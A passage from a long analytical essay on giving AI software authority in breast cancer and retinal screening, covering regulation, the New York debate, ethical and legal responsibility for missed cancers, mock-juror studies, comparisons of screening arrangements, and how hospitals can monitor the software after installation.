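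Clear negatives are attractive cases to leave to software because they take up a lot of specialists' time and few involve disease. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer for about every 5,800 examinations tagged as normal, compared with one for every 160 examinations overall. Software that is only allowed to clear people also cannot cause an unnecessary biopsy, so a regulator only has to worry about missed disease.

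The standard software should meet depends on whether patients could otherwise see a specialist. IDx-DR often examines people who would otherwise not be examined. Women in the German screening programme already have two radiologists, and Vara's software would replace both for those it clears. Allowing Vara's software to decide alone is therefore the bolder decision, even though its estimated error rate is far lower than IDx-DR's. The case for allowing it would be stronger in a region where women wait months for a reading.

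### The rules in the United States, Europe and Britain

The FDA authorized IDx-DR through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device that pose low to moderate risk. The decision created a category, "retinal diagnostic software device", with conditions that also apply to later products. Makers must test the program under realistic conditions, measure how results vary between users and cameras, train users, and warn that the program does not screen for other diseases. A later product can usually take a shorter route by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA cleared another retinal program, EyeArt, in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a third, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

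Makers often update their software after approval. IDx had to give the FDA a protocol specifying how large a change would require a new submission. In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve a maker's plan for future changes along with the device. Changes that stay within the plan need no new submission.

In the European Union, both ChestLink and Vara's software are in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. The EU's AI Act automatically treats AI in such medical devices as high-risk, which brings further duties, including human oversight. Lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Vara presents ATMON as the oversight the Act requires, but that is open to question, since people would oversee a site's statistics and nobody would look at an individual woman's images.

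A certificate allows a company to sell software, but each country's screening programme decides whether to use it. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the NHS on screening, does not currently recommend AI for reading mammograms. The EDITH trial could change that for software that replaces one of two readers, but it will not show whether software can clear women without a human reader, because a specialist still looks at every image in the trial.

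### The dispute in New York

Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system* reports that Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, proposed having software do the first reading and radiologists check only the images it flagged. Speaking at a Crain's New York Business panel on 25 March 2026, he said he expected "major savings" and better access to breast screening, and asked the other hospital chiefs why they should not press New York State to change its rules. Sandra Scott, who runs a small hospital with tight finances, agreed. Federal clearance is another obstacle, since RT Medical says the FDA has never cleared autonomous software for mammography.

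The main supporting figure came from David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, who said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his network's software is wrong "only about 3 times out of 10,000". He also called the software better than people, but the report of his remarks includes no comparable figure for radiologists. His figure means little without the length of follow-up. In the British AIMS data, about 85 of every 10,000 women whom Google's program cleared had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, compared with about 103 of every 10,000 cleared by the first human reader. Excluding cancers found at the next screen, the program's figure was about 30.

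Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that readings by AI alone "would immediately result in patient harm and death". He cited no study either. The closest evidence is ScreenTrustCAD, where software as the only reader found about as many cancers as two radiologists. That supports Katz more than anything said on the panel, but radiologists also read every mammogram in the study, so no woman depended on the software alone. The study tested one program in one city and did not cover the other X-rays Katz mentioned. Katz's plan would go well beyond what Vara's certificate allows, because the software would clear every woman it did not flag, including those whose images were slightly doubtful.

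Seth, a radiologist who works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, argued in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that software detects findings but doesn't judge what they mean for a particular patient. Such judgement matters less in screening, where most women have no symptoms and the question is whether to recall them. He also argued that results from controlled tests often fail to carry over to practice. He disputed the savings too, putting radiologists' salaries below 1% of hospital operating costs, though even that is a lot of money in a large hospital system.

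His main objection was that without a radiologist, responsibility for an error is spread among the hospital, the doctor who ordered the scan and the software company. He wrote that current systems are approved only to support clinicians' decisions and that companies disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. IDx-DR is an exception on both points, but it is hard to find another company that has accepted liability for its software's diagnoses.

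## Who should answer for a mistake

Suppose software flags a shadow on Anna's mammogram. Her radiologist examines it, takes it for normal tissue and clears her, but a year later a cancer appears in the same spot. On Beth's mammogram, the radiologist notices a faint shadow, but the software gives the image a very low score for cancer. The radiologist follows the software and clears her, and a year later she too has cancer. Each woman could blame the radiologist, the hospital that installed the software, or the company that made it.

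### Whether anyone is responsible

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody may be responsible for some harms caused by machines that learn. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The operator is responsible if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But a learning machine gets its rules from experience, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

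One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy samples. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. A false alarm can do a patient serious harm, but Matthias thought it unjust to blame a programmer who had made the safer choice and whose program had known limits. He also rejected the remedy of having an expert check every result, because the program was meant for places without an expert.

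The argument fits current mammography software less well than the machines he had in mind, such as lifts that keep adapting to a building's traffic. The weights of a typical mammography program stay fixed until its maker releases a new version, so the maker can measure how often each version fails. The maker could predict that the software would miss a certain share of tumours, though nobody could have predicted that it would miss Beth's, and whoever set the cut-off accepted that share. Beth also had an expert on hand, unlike patients tested with IDx-DR, who often do not.

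Another reply separates blame from the duty to explain. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, discusses a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the family an explanation and an apology, because he caused the death and had a duty to avoid hitting people. By the same reasoning, Beth's radiologist owes her an explanation even if it was reasonable to follow the software.

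*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* objects that such replies do not close the gap. Appealing to clinical standards assumes that a doctor who meets them has done everything morality requires, and tracing the causes of a harm implicates too many people. The paper proposes that the parties share responsibility. This is sensible only if each party has a definite task, since otherwise everyone can blame someone else. The company could answer for disclosing which tumours its program tends to miss, the hospital for checking the cut-off on its own machines, and the radiologist for examining the image.

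If all three did their part and the software still missed Beth's tumour, nobody is to blame. But the same can be true when two careful radiologists miss a tumour. Beth would then need compensation, and Matthias himself notes that societies spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

### Blame for the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that too much blame falls on the nearest human operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

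Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident.

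Elish's idea fits Beth's radiologist better than Anna's. Anna's radiologist saw the flag, examined the spot and made a decision. Beth's radiologist may have had a long list of images scored as low-risk by the software. Radiologists in PRAIM read such images quickly, and a hospital that bought software to save reading time cannot fairly blame a radiologist for reading them quickly. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* argues similarly that hospitals should not require doctors to review software's output if the review is beyond their abilities.

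### Duties before anything goes wrong

Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Responsibility beyond design*, focus on duties that might prevent harm rather than on blame afterward. They argue that a doctor who uses diagnostic AI should know what kind of data it processes, what task it was built for and what range of outputs is reasonable. Doctors should also watch for a decline in the software's accuracy and in their own skills. They want these duties added to the tasks that trainee radiologists must master before working unsupervised.

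Most of this is reasonable. A radiologist who knows that a program ignores earlier mammograms can judge its flags better. But an individual can't do much to monitor accuracy, since even a whole screening site misses too few cancers in a year for a rise to show. The hospital and the maker are better placed to monitor it because they can pool results from many readers and sites. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* questions whether clinicians, who trained in medicine rather than computing, should be responsible for supervising AI at all.

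### Whether doctors ought to defer

If a program is more accurate than a doctor, the doctor arguably has a duty to follow it, because patients are owed the best available diagnosis and overruling the program makes a correct one less likely. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) treats how much weight doctors should give a machine's advice as an open question that deserves more study. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, argues that doctors can rely on a program without knowing its reasons.

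The argument is strongest when the doctor knows nothing that the program doesn't. In the earlier example, a doctor and a program disagree on 200 cases, and the program is right in 150. A doctor who can't tell which 150 those are should always defer. But suppose that in 20 of the 200 cases, the doctor knows something the program doesn't, such as that a scar explains the shadow, and is right in 18 of them. Overruling the program only in those 20 gives 166 correct answers, compared with 150 for always deferring.

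Anna's radiologist therefore had a good reason to overrule the flag if a mammogram from three years earlier showed an identical shadow, and a weaker reason if the shadow only looked harmless.

Patients' values also limit a doctor's duty to defer to the program. Suppose a flag means a 5% chance of cancer. If a woman considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad as a needless recall, she should have further tests at any chance above about 2%. A frail woman of 85 who would probably decline treatment might consider it only five times as bad, which puts her threshold at about 17%. Both women could accept the program's estimate and reasonably make opposite choices. So doctors have, at most, a duty to defer to the program's probability, not to a recommendation based on it.

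### Proven accuracy or reasons

Neither radiologist could ask the software why it gave its score. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that such explanations matter less than accuracy. *"Just" accuracy?* recounts his point that doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works. They prescribe lithium, for example, although nobody fully understands how it helps.

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies that a doctor who can't explain a decision gives less effective and less respectful care, even if the software is reliable. Chan would allow unexplained outputs only when the patient's situation is desperate or when the doctor can confirm the output independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker. Anna's flag meets the second condition because the radiologist can examine the place it marks. Beth's low score is harder to confirm because the radiologist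 would have to search the whole image again.

Requiring a program to give reasons also helps only if the reasons are true. *Challenges and Limitations* cites a *Lancet* article by Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that current methods cannot reliably explain a program's individual decisions and recommend thorough testing instead. Such tests have to rule out shortcuts like the hip-fracture program's reliance on hospital routine. London's position seems right for reading images if "proven accuracy" means accuracy on the hospital's own patients, in tests designed to expose these shortcuts.

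The reasons for a decision matter more when it denies someone a scarce treatment. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fairness requires an explanation in such cases, because accuracy alone does not show that the criteria were fair.

### What patients accept

The public seems to agree with London about medicine, at least after some thought. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days comparing hypothetical AI systems. They preferred accuracy to explanations in the two medical scenarios, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in the other two. Because there were only 36 jurors, the study is better evidence of how people reason about the question than of what the public thinks.

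People are warier of medical AI when asked about it in general than when asked about a specific use. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Yet 65% said they would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening. The survey took place weeks after ChatGPT's release, so opinions may have changed since.

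In the 2026 study *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients consistently wanted an identifiable person to make the decisions, and doctors accepted that they would remain accountable even for systems they did not fully control. However, a patient who insists that a doctor have the final say may get a less accurate result.

### How mock jurors assign blame

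Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how ordinary people would judge radiologists such as Anna's and Beth's. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in imaginary lawsuits over a missed brain bleed or a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what the jurors read about the software. These are the results for the brain bleed:

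| What jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of software | 56% |
| Software also missed the bleed | 50% |
| Software also missed it, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| Software found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of the software's all-clears that are wrong. With five versions, no group can have had many more than 270 people, so the gap between 56% and 50% could be due to chance, but the rise to nearly 75% is too large for that. A radiologist who overrules a correct flag seems to be worse off than one who had no software. Agreeing with software that is wrong gives little protection unless jurors learn how often it makes mistakes.

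It makes some sense to blame Anna's radiologist more than Beth's, because Anna's radiologist was warned and could have acted. But jurors see only the disagreements that ended badly. The AIMS panels overruled the program on 93 women with cancer, and on about 25 times as many women who had no missed cancer to sue over. Anna's jury should hear how often such flags are false alarms.

Hindsight also makes Anna's radiologist harder to defend. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a specialist who missed it. Some hospitals permanently store the software's marks with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. In Anna's lawsuit, such a mark would show exactly where the radiologist should have looked.

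Blame also depends on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the software's result. In a follow-up, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read that software had correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had missed it. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the flag visible, nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. Reading twice takes more time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would protect a radiologist such as Beth's, whose software missed the disease.

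Fear of lawsuits could push radiologists to follow the software even when they have good reason not to. Suppose a radiologist normally treats a missed cancer as 50 times as bad as a needless recall, but as 75 times as bad when the software's stored flag could appear in court. The radiologist would then recall women with a 1.3% chance of cancer, rather than about 2%, and more healthy women would have further tests. Grayson Baird, a researcher, told Penn State that patients bear the burden through anxiety and extra tests.

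Experiments on treatment advice suggest that people don't always favour obedience to software. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting a program's advice on a chemotherapy dose. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. It included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American cases usually go to lay juries.

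When the program advised the standard dose, participants rated rejecting the advice 0.5 to 0.7 points less reasonable than accepting it, on a seven-point scale. When it advised a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting got similar ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues call those ratings statistically equivalent, but their test counted gaps of up to about 0.8 points as equivalent, which is larger than the effect they found for standard advice. The data for the German doctors don't rule out a preference of up to 0.67 points for accepting. The researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

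The jurors in these experiments didn't hear lawyers or expert witnesses or discuss the case with each other, so the percentages don't predict verdicts, and the differences between versions are more informative.

### What a patient has to prove against a doctor

In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice must generally prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby injured her. The duty is to meet the standard of care, which is what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, and since *Bolitho* (1997) that body's opinion must also withstand logical analysis.

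The standard of care could come to require software as more clinics adopt it. If nearly every screening programme used it, a radiologist who ignored its flags would have trouble finding colleagues to defend that choice. Courts have occasionally required a precaution before the profession did. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held two eye doctors negligent for not giving a 32-year-old a simple test for glaucoma, although their profession did not expect it for patients under 40. Few courts have followed that decision, so a lawsuit is unlikely to make mammography software compulsory before most radiologists use it.

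The standard can also count against relying on software. A clinic would be hard to defend if it let a program clear women without a radiologist when regulators had authorised the program only to assist one. Legal scholars such as Price have warned that doctors also risk liability when they follow unusual advice from AI, because the law favours standard care.

Even if the radiologist was negligent, Anna and Beth must show that the year's delay harmed them. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and cut his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived even with prompt treatment. Many American states, however, allow patients to claim compensation for a lost chance.

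No court seems to have published a judgment yet on a radiologist who overruled or followed a modern image-reading program. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and the rest take years. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites Berlin's data from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit involving ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first involving CT after eight years, and the first involving MRI after four.

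Hospitals can be liable too. In the NHS, the hospital trust usually pays for its employees' negligence. A trust could also be negligent itself, for example if it installed software without checking the cut-off and ignored a sudden change in recalls.

### When the maker is liable

Anna has little reason to sue the software company, because its program found her tumour. Beth might sue, but a missed cancer doesn't prove that the program is defective, since even an excellent one misses some. In the United States, she would typically have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, or that the company had failed to warn of a known weakness. A company can usually meet its duty to warn by telling the doctor rather than the patient.

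Federal law can also block such claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the design of medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Most image-reading software has gone through less strict review, which generally leaves such claims open. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that patients may struggle to prove what caused an error when nobody can trace how the program reached its result. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* observed that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

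The European Union's new Product Liability Directive should make Beth's claim easier. It explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

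The directive also offers a legal answer to Matthias. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and a maker remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour. However, the maker may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive unless someone later modifies them substantially.

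Radiologists disagree about how to divide responsibility. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a harmful result from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Contracts could settle the matter in advance, as they do for IDx-DR, whose maker accepts liability for its results.

*Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (2026) proposes insurance or funds to compensate patients separately from anyone's personal liability. Sweden already has patient insurance that pays for avoidable injuries, including some missed diagnoses, without proof of negligence. With such insurance, Beth could get help without having to show whether the radiologist, the hospital or the company was at fault. A fund could charge AI makers according to their programs' error records,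 so that they still have a reason to reduce errors.

### A wrong verdict on a painting

A buyer who relies on a program's mistaken verdict on a painting loses money, but the new EU directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. The buyer's best protection is a written guarantee from the seller or the auction house.

In 2005 Christie's sold *Odalisque* for about £1.7 million as a work by the Russian painter Boris Kustodiev. An English judge decided in 2012 that Kustodiev probably had not painted it, and the buyer got a refund under the auction house's guarantee of authorship. The buyer's negligence claim failed because Christie's had disclaimed responsibility in its terms. Such guarantees usually expire after about five years, and some do not apply if the catalogue reflected accepted scholarly opinion at the time. A program's attribution is not scholarly opinion, so an auction house that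 relied mainly on software might find that exception harder to use.

Sellers can also lose out. Sotheby's sold a version of *The Cardsharps* for £42,000 in 2006 as the work of a follower of Caravaggio, and the scholar Denis Mahon later declared it an original. The former owner sued, but in 2015 an English judge ruled that Sotheby's had been entitled to rely on its own specialists' visual assessment. So an auction house is unlikely to be negligent today merely for not consulting a program.

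Suing the software company would be harder still. Its contract is usually with the owner who ordered the test, and a certificate that gives an 85% probability doesn't guarantee that the painting is genuine. One wrong attribution doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because about 15 in every 100 paintings given that probability should turn out not to be by the artist. To show that the company's percentages were misleading, the buyer would need the results for many other paintings, and the company may be the only one that has them.

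## How much authority to give the software

Whether Beth's radiologist was right to rely on a low score depends partly on what job the hospital had given the software. A screening programme can use it in roughly five ways. The software can show its marks when a radiologist asks for them, replace one of two readers, sort the images so that some get fewer readers, clear the most normal ones by itself, or read everything alone. Each option leaves people fewer chances to catch the software's errors than the one before, so each needs stronger evidence.

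### From prompt to sole reader

Software that gives prompts only when a radiologist asks for them does not reduce the number of readings. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a test in which a program raised readers' AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 while the time per case stayed at about two and a half minutes. Because a radiologist still judges every image, reading experiments like this and a trial run on the hospital's own images are enough evidence to start using the software. Given the experience with computer-aided detection (CAD), hospitals should keep counting cancers and recalls after they install it.

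Before software replaces a second reader, someone should compare the new pair with the full double-reading process, including arbitration. Pairing a radiologist with a program is attractive because they miss different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* set a program's cut-off to match the sensitivity of first readers on 249,402 Danish screenings. The program found fewer of the cancers that screening had detected than the first readers did (1,166 against 1,252) but flagged more interval cancers (126 against 39), so the totals were almost identical.

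When a radiologist and software read mammograms together, arbitration keeps them from recalling too many women. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, including a German simulation that recalled every woman whom either the radiologist or the software flagged. The recall rate rose from 13.4% to 25.5%, but no more cancers were found. The 25.5% figure is an upper limit, from a centre with unusually difficult cases. It also matters which reader the software replaces. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were the more experienced ones, so the researchers expected to lose some detections by replacing them.

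Sorting needs a randomised trial that counts interval cancers, because it removes the second reader for about nine women in ten. In MASAI, radiologists saw the software's marks only on images that scored 8 or more out of 10. They recalled women in the top 1% of scores unless the flag was an obvious false alarm, so the software considerably influenced which women were recalled.

The evidence for letting software clear normal examinations should be a long follow-up of women whom it would have cleared. Human checks of these examinations take a lot of time for each cancer found. At the rates in PRAIM, two readers who each spent the median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal would need about 50 hours of reading to find one cancer.

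No trial has treated software's all-clears as final for every woman, and programmes with enough radiologists should wait for such a trial before making software the sole reader. Even then, people could review the examinations it flags, where each hour of reading finds many more cancers. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the GEMINI study, senior readers reviewed 1,345 examinations that only the software had flagged. They recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Based on the recorded times, they spent at most about five hours of reading per cancer, even with three readers on every case.

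### Ten thousand women under each arrangement

The published studies covered different women and used different programs and cut-offs, so the table below applies each study's ratios to the same baseline, the MASAI control group. When two radiologists read each mammogram, screening finds 50 cancers per 10,000 such women, and another 18 appear within two years.

Converting detection rates into missed cancers requires two assumptions. When an arrangement finds fewer cancers than double reading, each cancer in the shortfall counts as one miss. When it finds more, each extra cancer counts as preventing only a seventh of a miss, because MASAI's 76 extra detections came with 11 fewer interval cancers.

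| Arrangement | Cancers missed | Needless recalls | Human reads, without arbitration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, no software | 18 | 150 | 20,000 | MASAI control group |
| Two radiologists with prompts | 17 | 150 | 20,000 | Assumes AI-STREAM's gain with one radiologist also holds for two |
| Software as second reader | 18 | 140 | 10,000 | ScreenTrustCAD |
| Sorting | 16 | 150 | 11,200 | MASAI |
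| Software clears normals, two radiologists read the rest | 18–20 | 110–130 | 8,600–10,000 | PRAIM tags and three simulations |
| Software alone, panel reviews its flags | 19 | 70 | 0 | ScreenTrustCAD |
| Software alone, no panel | 18–19 | 260 | 0 | AIMS |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the ratios for ScreenTrustCAD. Sossavi and colleagues give the recall rates and list the three simulations. The panel in the second-to-last row would have about 650 women to discuss if the software flagged as many women as Google's program did in AIMS.

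The arrangements require very different numbers of human reads but differ little in missed cancers, and chance could explain most of the differences in missed cancers. A fuller comparison would follow the women for decades, as *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* does by modelling 10,000 women over 50 years.

### The assumptions that change the ranking

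The panel matters most. Software alone causes the fewest needless recalls of any option in the table when there is a panel, and the most when there isn't. Without a panel, sorting misses fewer cancers and causes fewer recalls than software alone. ScreenTrustCAD and AIMS used different programs and cut-offs, which explains part of the gap between software alone with and without a panel.

If the panel stays, the choice between sorting and software alone depends on how bad a missed cancer is. Sorting misses three fewer cancers and causes 80 more needless recalls, so it is better only if one miss is worse than about 27 needless recalls. But MASAI did not establish that sorting reduces interval cancers. If the true figure for sorting is 18 rather than 16, it misses only one fewer, and the break-even point rises to 80. Two people could accept every number in the table and still choose differently.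 (Neither calculation puts a price on the 11,200 readings, which would favour software alone.)

The cut-off can matter as much as the arrangement. One Danish simulation in the review by Sossavi and colleagues tested software as a second reader at two cut-offs. Scaled to the same 10,000 women, the more sensitive cut-off gives about 19 missed cancers and 200 needless recalls, and the stricter one gives about 23 missed cancers and 150 needless recalls. The losses in detection could be due to chance, but the simulation is a reason not to choose an arrangement before considering the cut-off.

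### What a human check needs

Most official documents promise human oversight. As in Langlotz's example of the lung scans, the person overseeing the software adds safety only by catching its errors. If the radiologist just glances at each all-clear, the hospital is paying for a review that adds little safety.

The most obvious requirement is time. A hospital can't count on radiologists to read images carefully if it has told them to work quickly. More time isn't always necessary, though. In GEMINI, reviewers settled 63% of the software's extra flags within 30 seconds, including those for three of the 11 cancers.

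Reviewers also need information that the software lacks. For more than half of the flags they dismissed, the GEMINI reviewers had checked earlier mammograms and seen no notable change. Adding people who look at the same images in the same way helps less. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration before the software's flag sent them back. Automation bias is another reason for radiologists to commit to a reading before they see the software's result.

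A radiologist who has to justify every override to a manager will soon stop overriding the software, even if formally allowed to. Staff can also defer to the software without being pressured to. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), from the Royal College of Radiologists, gives an illustrative case in which software sorts head scans by urgency. A radiographer notices a bleed in a child's brain but doesn't raise it, assuming that the software will. The software was never meant for children, and the report comes hours late. The department responds by moving every child's head scan to the top of the list.

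Feedback is the requirement hospitals most easily neglect. Hospitals should tell reviewers when a flag they accepted was a false alarm, and when a woman whose flag they dismissed later has cancer. Otherwise, reviewers may learn very little about when the software is wrong, even after ten years.

### Proving a low miss rate

Suppose the software clears n women, and years of follow-up find cancer in none of them. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The highest miss rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is given by

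e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that the software misses cancer in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the women it clears, a programme needs 30,000 cleared women with no cancers found during follow-up. At an average PRAIM site, the software would clear about 13,000 women a year, so reaching that number would take more than two years, and following the last of the women would take another two or three. If follow-up finds one cancer, the same claim requires about 47,000 women, and if it finds two, about 63,000.

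In mammography, a large set of examinations tagged normal is unlikely to contain no cancers. PRAIM's radiologists found about 1.7 cancers per 10,000 normal-tagged examinations, so 30,000 of them would contain about five, plus any that the radiologists overlooked. If the true rate is above 1 in 10,000, more follow-up cannot show that it is lower. A programme therefore has to choose a rate it will tolerate, preferably by measuring how many cancers two radiologists miss in the same group of women.

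It also has to notice if the rate gets worse. It would need about 52,000 cleared women with known outcomes to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling from 1.7 per 10,000. One site would take four years to clear that many women and twelve sites would take four months, though the follow-up would still take years. That is a strong argument for pooling records nationally.

All of this assumes the software stays the same. Vara updated its program ten times during PRAIM, which leaves about 25,000 normal-tagged examinations per version, too few to support even the simplest claim. Some of those updates may not have changed the scores. If an update does change them, the count of examinations should start again unless the maker can show that the old and new versions clear nearly the same women.

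For paintings, the number of proven cases may never start to grow, because there is no equivalent of a later diagnosis to show whether an attribution was right. Until there are enough proven cases to test attribution software against, it is hard to justify giving it more than the lowest level of authority.

### Signals that arrive sooner

No hospital can wait five years to learn that something has gone wrong, so it has to track measures that reveal problems sooner, and the quickest is the share of women flagged. If a program normally flags 6.5% of women and a service screens 350 a week, the service should expect about 23 flags a week, and more than 37 would be very unlikely by chance. Google's program in London flagged 11% to 12%, which would be about 40 a week at a service that size, so a limit of 37 would probably have caught the problem in the first week.

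The Royal College of Radiologists reports that a program's recall rate tripled to nearly half of all examinations after a routine upgrade to a mammography system. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, and a new cut-off fixed the problem.

A steady flag rate is much weaker evidence, because a program could flag the same number of women and pick the wrong ones. The distribution of scores is more informative, because it can show a shift among women well below the cut-off. But it can't show whether a new machine, a different mix of women or a real change in disease caused the shift, and neither measure can be used to count missed cancers.

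Disagreement between software and radiologists is another useful signal. In the Royal College of Radiologists' example, disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, and the department reviews those cases. A fall in disagreement should raise the same suspicion, since it could mean that the software has improved or that radiologists have stopped checking the images themselves.

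In blind re-reading, radiologists read a sample of cleared images without knowing the result. This is the only quick check that looks directly for missed cancers. A random sample of practical size will usually contain no missed cancers, though sampling mostly from images scored just below the cut-off should improve the odds. Re-reading still won't find cancers that neither people nor software can detect, or rare ones to which the software gives very low scores.

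### Installing it and keeping watch

The software should first score real patients without anyone seeing the results. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests using this period to calculate the additional cases the software would have found, as a share of all confirmed cases. The hospital can also use the period to set the cut-off on its own machines, if it allows enough time. Before the GEMINI study, the software's maker recommended recalibration, but time constraints and governance rules prevented it. The software then flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in earlier data from the same site.

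Nobody can interpret the signals above without tracking software versions. Since October 2024, British providers have had to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year it was installed. The college also describes an update to a program that measures lung nodules. On scans that both versions had analysed, the old and new versions counted different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. Running both versions on the same scans before switching would have revealed these differences.

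Stopping rules work best if the hospital writes them down before a dispute arises. The college lets each department set the limits, and lists extra sampling and suspension among the possible responses. It asks for one named person to be responsible for monitoring, and for staff to report incidents to the regulator themselves rather than rely on the maker. It also recommends that staff practise overriding wrong results on simulated cases. ReachMD's *Guiding the Future* (2025) reports similar advice from the European Society of Radiology, including that makers and hospitals share monitoring duties.

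The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) ties the evidence a tool needs to its complexity and impact, both of which can grow after purchase. The College's *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*, a consultation draft, warns of "scope creep" beyond the approved use. A hospital can give software more authority this way without deciding to. For example, software bought as a second reader is already clearing women alone if radiologists come to accept every low score after a glance.

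Hospitals also need people who can take over when the software can't read an examination. In GEMINI, an old coding fault kept the images of 4,992 women (29%) from reaching the software, and another 1,260 examinations fell outside what it could read. If the service had already given up its second readers, more than 6,000 women would have had only one reading or a long wait. The software read the images of fewer than two-thirds of the eligible women, and at that rate replacing the second reader saves 32% of readings rather than 50%. Regular sessions without the software would keep radiologists in practice, a precaution suggested by the possible loss of skill among doctors who use AI in colonoscopy.

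### Starting now or waiting for proof

The case for starting early is strong where radiologists are scarce. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the MASAI researchers think their results could justify adoption, particularly where there are staff shortages. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports that sensitivity was higher with the software across age groups and levels of breast density.

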